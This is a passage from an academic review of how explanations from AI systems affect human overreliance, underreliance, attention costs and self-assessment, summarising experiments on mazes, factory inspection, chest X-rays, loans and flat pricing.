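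Li and colleagues model a doctor who wants to look skilled. She may reject advice she believes, because deferring would suggest that the machine understands the case better than she does. This motive is distinct from mistaken beliefs and from the effort of paying attention. In the model, hiding the machine's reasons can improve decisions, because even skilled doctors then defer to it and deferring is no longer a sign of weakness. A researcher could test for this motive by varying whether colleagues can see that the doctor changed her answer, since this would not alter her beliefs or the effort of reading the scan.

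## What experiments show about the models' predictions

Most of the experimenters discussed here wanted to compare explanations rather than estimate an attention cost, so their results test the models only indirectly. The most direct evidence concerns the prediction that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the machine's answer takes less effort than doing the task.

### Cheaper checking

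Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five maze studies with 731 crowdworkers. The simulated AI suggested the right exit in about 80 per cent of the mazes, close to people's unaided accuracy of 83.5 per cent in pilot runs. Some participants also saw the AI's route to the exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it.

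The study of difficulty used grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. Half of its 340 participants saw only the suggestion, and the other half also saw a highlighted route. Other studies varied the route's format and the bonus for a right answer. A positive figure in the table means that people accepted more wrong suggestions in the condition named first:

| Comparison | Difference | 95 per cent interval |
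|---|---|---|
| No route vs highlighted route, easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| No route vs highlighted route, medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| No route vs highlighted route, hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written vs highlighted route, medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written vs highlighted route, hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 1 cent vs 50 cents, hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The figures appear to be differences in log-odds. If so, someone who accepted half of the wrong suggestions in hard mazes with no route highlighted would accept about 15 per cent of them with a route highlighted.

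The estimated benefit of a highlighted route rises with maze difficulty, as the cost-benefit account predicts. But the intervals for easy and medium mazes are wide enough to include the estimate for hard ones. The study therefore shows that a highlighted route helps in hard mazes, but it doesn't establish that the route helps more there than in easier ones. People accepted far fewer wrong suggestions in easy mazes to begin with, so there was little overreliance for a route to reduce.

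The comparison of formats is more informative for the attention models. A written list of turns contains the same information as a highlighted route, so the two differ in reading effort (λe) but not in how well they reveal a mistake. People with the written list relied on wrong suggestions about as much as people with no route. *Beyond the Black Box* predicts this for someone who finds an explanation too laborious to read. The result also counts against the idea that people trust a machine more just because it offers an explanation, since the written list would then have increased overreliance. The evidence is weaker because Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited the 170 people in the written condition separately and compared them with the earlier group, rather than assigning people to formats at random.

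An exploratory study coloured the AI's suggested route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. With so few people, the true rate of accepting wrong suggestions could still be several per cent. The blue line also appeared only when the AI was wrong, so it was practically an error message.

The study of bonuses had 114 participants. Each worked for both the lower and the higher bonus, in random order, and half saw highlighted routes. The higher bonus and the highlighted routes each reduced overreliance. *Beyond the Black Box* also predicts that explanations matter more when the stakes are low. Vasconcelos and colleagues don't report how the two effects interact, although their data could show it.

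So the prediction about easier checking has good support, at least in a task where an explanation can prove an answer wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that most highlights on images or text do not provide such proof.

### Accuracy

Senoner and colleagues studied people doing tasks from their own jobs. Factory workers at Siemens each inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects, making 9,600 assessments in all, which implies 48 workers. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists each looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Everybody saw a score from an AI, and a randomly chosen part of each group also saw a heatmap. In each cell below, the figure for the score alone comes first and the figure with a heatmap second:

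| Per cent | Factory workers | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 → 96.3 | 79.1 → 83.8 |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0 → 93.0 | 90.4 → 90.4 |
| Correct predictions rejected | 6.5 → 1.4 | 27.6 → 17.9 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 13.6 → 3.1 | 42.3 → 49.2 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items that people catch and the share of sound items that they pass. The AI alone scored 95.6 per cent on the products and 82.2 per cent on the X-rays, slightly below both groups with heatmaps. The radiologists' gain came entirely from fewer false alarms, as the share of healthy patients they cleared rose from about 68 to 77 per cent.

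Other experiments found no such gain. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, had 288 people decide on eight loan applications each. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's prediction, confidence and stated accuracy. Each of the other four groups also saw one type of explanation: similar cases, the weight of each feature, a rule or a counterfactual. Feature weights did not significantly improve accuracy, and pairwise comparisons found no differences between the six groups. With about 48 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, a paper on explanations and self-knowledge, cites work by Cecil and colleagues that found negligible effects and work by Bauer and colleagues in which performance declined.

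The difference may lie in how easily people can check what they are shown. A factory worker who sees a red patch on a circuit board can compare it with a picture of a faultless product, which Siemens routinely provides. A crowdworker with little experience of lending can see that income counted against an applicant, but cannot tell whether it should have counted that much. This explanation fits the maze results, but neither experiment varied how easy it was to check.

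The attention models don't imply that explanations always improve accuracy. In *Beyond the Black Box*, accuracy rises only once explanations are dependable enough to take people out of the search interval. If some explanations pass this threshold and others don't, experiments should find a mixture of gains and null results, but many other theories would predict the same mixture. Without an estimate of ξ for each experiment, the results are compatible with the threshold but hardly test it.

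### Underreliance

The same model also predicts that when explanations become good enough to improve accuracy, overreliance should fall and underreliance should rise. Neither of Senoner and colleagues' experiments shows this pattern. Both kinds of error fell among the factory workers. Among the radiologists, underreliance fell and overreliance appears to have risen, although Senoner and colleagues give no significance test for the rise.

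Compared with radiologists who saw only the AI's score, those who saw heatmaps had 35 per cent fewer disagreements with its correct predictions but only 12 per cent fewer with its wrong ones. If the heatmaps had merely made the radiologists more deferential, the two percentages should have been about the same.

These results contradict the claim that underreliance generally rises, but they don't refute the theorem, because its conditions probably weren't met. The theorem requires a machine that is less accurate than a person working alone, and neither experiment had a group without the AI to test this. It also assumes that an explanation is only evidence about the machine. But a heatmap can also give a worker information about the product, by drawing her attention to a loose component she would have missed, and both kinds of error can then fall at the same time.

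Cau and Spano's exploratory analysis also suggests that overreliance can fall without underreliance rising. It estimates an effect of +0.87 for counterfactual explanations on the log-odds of a correct decision, and an interaction of −0.84 with correct predictions. If wrong predictions are the reference case, as is usual for such a model, people with counterfactuals did better when the AI was wrong and about the same when it was right (0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03). Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals improve decisions overall but can confuse people when the AI is right. The reference group seems to be the participants without any AI, so the figures don't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

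Research on cognitive forcing shows a clearer trade-off. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that participants in the earlier forcing experiment accepted fewer of the AI's wrong predictions but also fewer of its correct ones. *Beyond the Black Box* predicts this combination for better explanations, but in the experiment it came from making people think harder.

### Load and time

Cau and Spano asked participants to rate the task's difficulty from 1 to 7 after each loan. Ratings were about 0.4 points lower when the AI was highly confident than when it was not, and the odds that participants agreed with it were about 3.4 times as high. This supports a basic feature of the attention models, that people put less effort into a case when the advice makes them more certain of the answer.

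The evidence that explanations change the load is weaker. The earlier finding that counterfactuals reduced load when the AI was right comes from an interaction of −0.48 points. This shows only that the gap in difficulty between correct and wrong predictions was wider with counterfactuals than in the reference group. Tasks with correct predictions may have felt easier, tasks with wrong ones harder, or both. That would fit the idea that a bad explanation makes people reconsider a case, but it was one result among many exploratory tests. Explanations that used similar past cases looked almost the same on the screen but had no measurable effect.

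People who enjoy thinking should behave as if they had a lower λ. Psychologists call this trait *need for cognition* and measure it with questionnaire items such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems." Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.78) or rated difficulty (p = 0.47) between people with high and low scores. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the trait to change the effect of explanations in hard mazes. They found no such change there, but did find one in an exploratory analysis of medium mazes. Perhaps enjoying thinking in general has little to do with how much effort a particular loan or maze requires.

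Time is a more objective measure. Factory workers took 5.01 seconds per image with the score alone and 4.88 seconds with a heatmap, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The radiologists' times did not differ significantly either. Heatmaps therefore improved accuracy without slowing people down noticeably. These averages could still hide large changes in individual cases, because in *Beyond the Black Box* effort falls after good explanations and rises after bad ones. None of these experiments varied time pressure, so they do not test the prediction that explanations add to effort when people are short of attention.

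### Changing people's view of themselves

*Knowing (Not) to Know*, published in *Information Systems Research*, reports two experiments in which explanations changed what people believed about themselves. In the basic attention models, by contrast, an explanation works by changing what the clinician believes about the machine.

In one experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of four flats. For each flat, they could delegate the prediction to an AI without seeing its answer. Some agents, chosen at random, first saw charts of how each feature of a flat, such as its floor area, affected the AI's predictions. Agents who didn't see the charts expected to come within 10 per cent of the listing price 54 per cent of the time, but did so 11 per cent of the time. Those who saw the charts expected to do so 44 per cent of the time and managed 14 per cent. The charts didn't significantly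 improve agents' own predictions or raise their opinion of the AI, but agents who saw them delegated 54 per cent of flats, compared with 41 per cent among those who didn't.

The average error across delegated and kept flats fell from about €335,000 to €184,000. The AI alone would have averaged an error of €114,000, so almost any push towards delegation would have helped. Some evidence suggests that agents also got better at choosing which flats to keep. Their errors on the flats they kept fell only when they had seen a flat's features before deciding whether to delegate it. If the charts had instead taught them to price flats, these errors should also have fallen when they decided without seeing the features.

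The other experiment, in April 2025, repeated the design with 200 finance and insurance workers and 30 loans. Participants without explanations overestimated their accuracy by 11.8 percentage points, and those with explanations by 4.2. The share of correct predictions rose from 63.2 to 66.0 per cent. Again, people's opinion of the AI hardly changed.

Confidence fell for nearly every sort of loan, not only where it was too high:

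| | Accuracy of a pilot group | Confidence without → with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Harder loans | 46.2 | 67.5 → 61.0 |
| Easier loans | 80.5 | 69.8 → 66.2 |

On the easier loans, participants were already underconfident and became more so. Their confidence fell more on the harder loans, which made up 70 per cent of the sample, so their self-assessment became more accurate overall. In a job where people handle most cases well, the same explanations could make their self-assessment less accurate.

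*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports that the effect on self-assessment appeared only when the AI's logic differed from the participant's own. A modeller could represent this by letting an explanation change the clinician's estimate of her own accuracy as well as her estimate of θ. The models that treat her accuracy as known leave out this effect on self-assessment.

### What people will pay

In the maze researchers' effort-discounting study, the 76 participants gave up 17 more of their 100 credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones (95 per cent interval 5 to 29). They gave up 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one (10 to 28). Credits were worth twice as much money in medium mazes, so the first difference was even larger in cents. Participants therefore ranked explanations as the cost-benefit account predicts. But the experiment can't show whether they paid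 the right amount, and the faulty rule for adjusting offers makes the exact figures unreliable.

*Preference for Explainable AI*, the study in which people posing as loan officers avoided or undervalued explanations, comes closer to testing the amount. Chan (2025) registered the design in advance in *Value of AI Explanations*. Participants predict whether an applicant repaid a loan that an AI has labelled high-risk, and bid for a one-line explanation that names the main feature behind the label. The computer then draws a random price, and anyone who bid at least that much pays the price and gets the explanation, so participants do best to bid exactly what the explanation is worth to them. Some participants see the explanation only after their prediction is final, so their bids can reflect only curiosity.

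Each participant bids for the explanation twice, first without extra information and then after receiving a private note that the applicant's two-year gap in employment was for an accredited training programme. The note should make the explanation more valuable. Suppose that high-risk applicants default 70 per cent of the time, and that the gap is the main reason for half of the high-risk labels. Without the note, the participant predicts default whatever the explanation is, so the explanation is worth nothing to her. With the note, suppose the risk falls to 30 per cent if the gap was the main reason and stays at 70 per cent otherwise. The average risk is then 50 per cent, so she is right half the time without the explanation and 70 per cent of the time with it.

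According to a summary of *Preference for Explainable AI* on Altiorem's website, bids fell by 25.6 per cent after the note. Bids rose by 23.7 per cent among people who had a short tutorial on how the note and the explanation fit together. Both groups bid in the same order, so a general loss of interest could explain the fall but not the difference between them. The result contradicts the assumption that people know what information is worth to them before they acquire it. It also suggests that their misjudgement is easy to correct, at least in a simple case.

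The same summary reports that in the main experiment, people whose bonus depended on repayment were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, which could reveal bias against some borrowers. According to the abstract of *Preference for Explainable AI*, this avoidance faded when the explanation was framed as purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden. Reading effort cannot easily account for this, because a financial explanation also takes effort to read. The attention models do not include a wish to avoid knowing that one is profiting from bias, because they assume that people turn down an explanation only to save effort.

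Ratings of explanations are weaker evidence of their value than bids. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and colleagues (2025) had lay people rate six styles of explanation in written scenarios, and found that the ratings depended on the context and on cognitive load. Participants made no decisions, so the study cannot show whether the explanations they preferred were worth more to them. Cau and Spano's participants found counterfactual explanations the hardest to understand, even though these may have helped them.

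### Thinking first, and explanations from language models

One form of cognitive forcing makes people answer before they see the AI's advice, which lets experimenters separate people's own judgment from their reliance on the AI. In their review of this design, Cau and Spano report hopes that it makes people think more critically, but also warnings from several studies that any improvement may come from closer agreement with the AI, including when it is wrong. In the attention models, an explanation can't save someone the effort she has already spent studying the case, so it can then help only by correcting her answer.

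The experiments on mazes, loans and flats used simulated AIs or small statistical models. A language model can write out its reasoning, and in the 2026 radiology experiment mentioned at the start, step-by-step reasoning worked best. That would fit the maze results if a radiologist can check each step against the scan. But a language model can also produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer, whereas a wrong route through a maze always crosses a wall. So written reasoning may be easy to read and still have a ξ close to one half, in which case making it even easier to read would not reduce overreliance. To find out, researchers need to record how often people accept right answers separately from how often they accept wrong ones.

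### Measuring attention costs, dependability and effort

Nobody can observe λ directly, so researchers have to infer it from how accuracy responds to rewards. With two equally likely states and an entropy cost,

ln(odds of being right) = (v + b) / λ

where b is the bonus for a right answer and v is whatever else a right answer is worth to the person, such as satisfaction. Suppose she is right 75 per cent of the time for a bonus of 1 cent and 88 per cent of the time for 50 cents. Solving the two equations puts λ at about 55 cents per nat and v at about 59 cents. A third bonus is then needed to check whether the formula holds at all.

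The maze study shows why v matters. If the bonus had been the participants' only reason to be right, raising it fifty-fold would have had the same effect as dividing λ by 50, and they should have made almost no mistakes. Instead, someone who accepted half of the wrong suggestions with a 1-cent bonus would have accepted about 28 per cent of them with a 50-cent bonus. Some participants said they enjoyed the mazes, so v may have been much larger than either bonus. A weak response to incentives, which Dean and Neligh found in their ball-counting task, would also produce a small drop in mistakes. Their method comes closest to a good measure of λ, because participants knew the prior and chose repeatedly under different rewards.

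The models' predictions can also depend on differences in accuracy that are hard to measure. In the earlier example, an explanation with ξ = 0.75 reduced effort at λ = 0.50 but increased it at λ = 0.57. These values correspond to unaided accuracies of 88.1 and 85.3 per cent. Estimating one person's accuracy to within two percentage points takes about 1,000 decisions.

To estimate ξ, a researcher needs to know how often explanations look good when the machine is reliable and when it is guessing, but with a real machine the researcher can't tell which is which. In the basic version of the model, only a guessing machine makes errors, so the share of wrong predictions whose explanations look good must equal 1 − ξ. The researcher could measure this share by asking a separate group to judge the explanations without knowing which predictions were right. Suppose the machine is right 75 per cent of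 the time, so that θ = 0.5, and the judges approve a quarter of the explanations for wrong predictions. Then ξ is 0.75, and the judges should approve about 58 per cent of the explanations for right predictions. If they approve 80 per cent instead, a single ξ cannot describe these explanations.

People's beliefs about ξ may also differ from its true value. In Cau and Spano's loan task, high-confidence predictions were right in two of four cases and low-confidence ones in three of four. Participants had practised on eight loans with the same mix and learned the right answer after each, yet they relied more on the high-confidence predictions. They had also read that the AI was 83 per cent accurate, but it was right in only five of the eight cases they judged.

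Simulated explanations give an experimenter the most control. The maze researchers in effect set ξ to 1, because a wrong route always crossed a wall, so they could not look for a threshold. A new study could look for one by sometimes hiding the part of a wrong route that crosses the wall and sometimes breaking a sound route, with a different frequency for each group. The study would have to be large, because in the example with λ = 0.5, raising ξ from 0.5 to 0.7 increases accuracy by only about one percentage point. Detecting that reliably would take roughly 16,000 decisions per group, even if the decisions were independent, whereas Senoner and colleagues' radiologists made 5,650 in total.

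Effort is also hard to measure. Ratings of difficulty are not in units of payoff, as the model requires, and response times include time spent reading the explanation, moving the mouse and daydreaming. Asking people what they would give up to avoid the work, as in the maze study, comes closest to measuring effort in the right units, but their answers also reflect how much more accurate they expect the explanation to make them. An experimenter could separate the two by paying the same amount for every completed case in one condition and paying only for right answers in another. Comparing the time people spend on cases where the explanation looks good and cases where it looks bad would then show whether they go back to the evidence when the explanation is bad.
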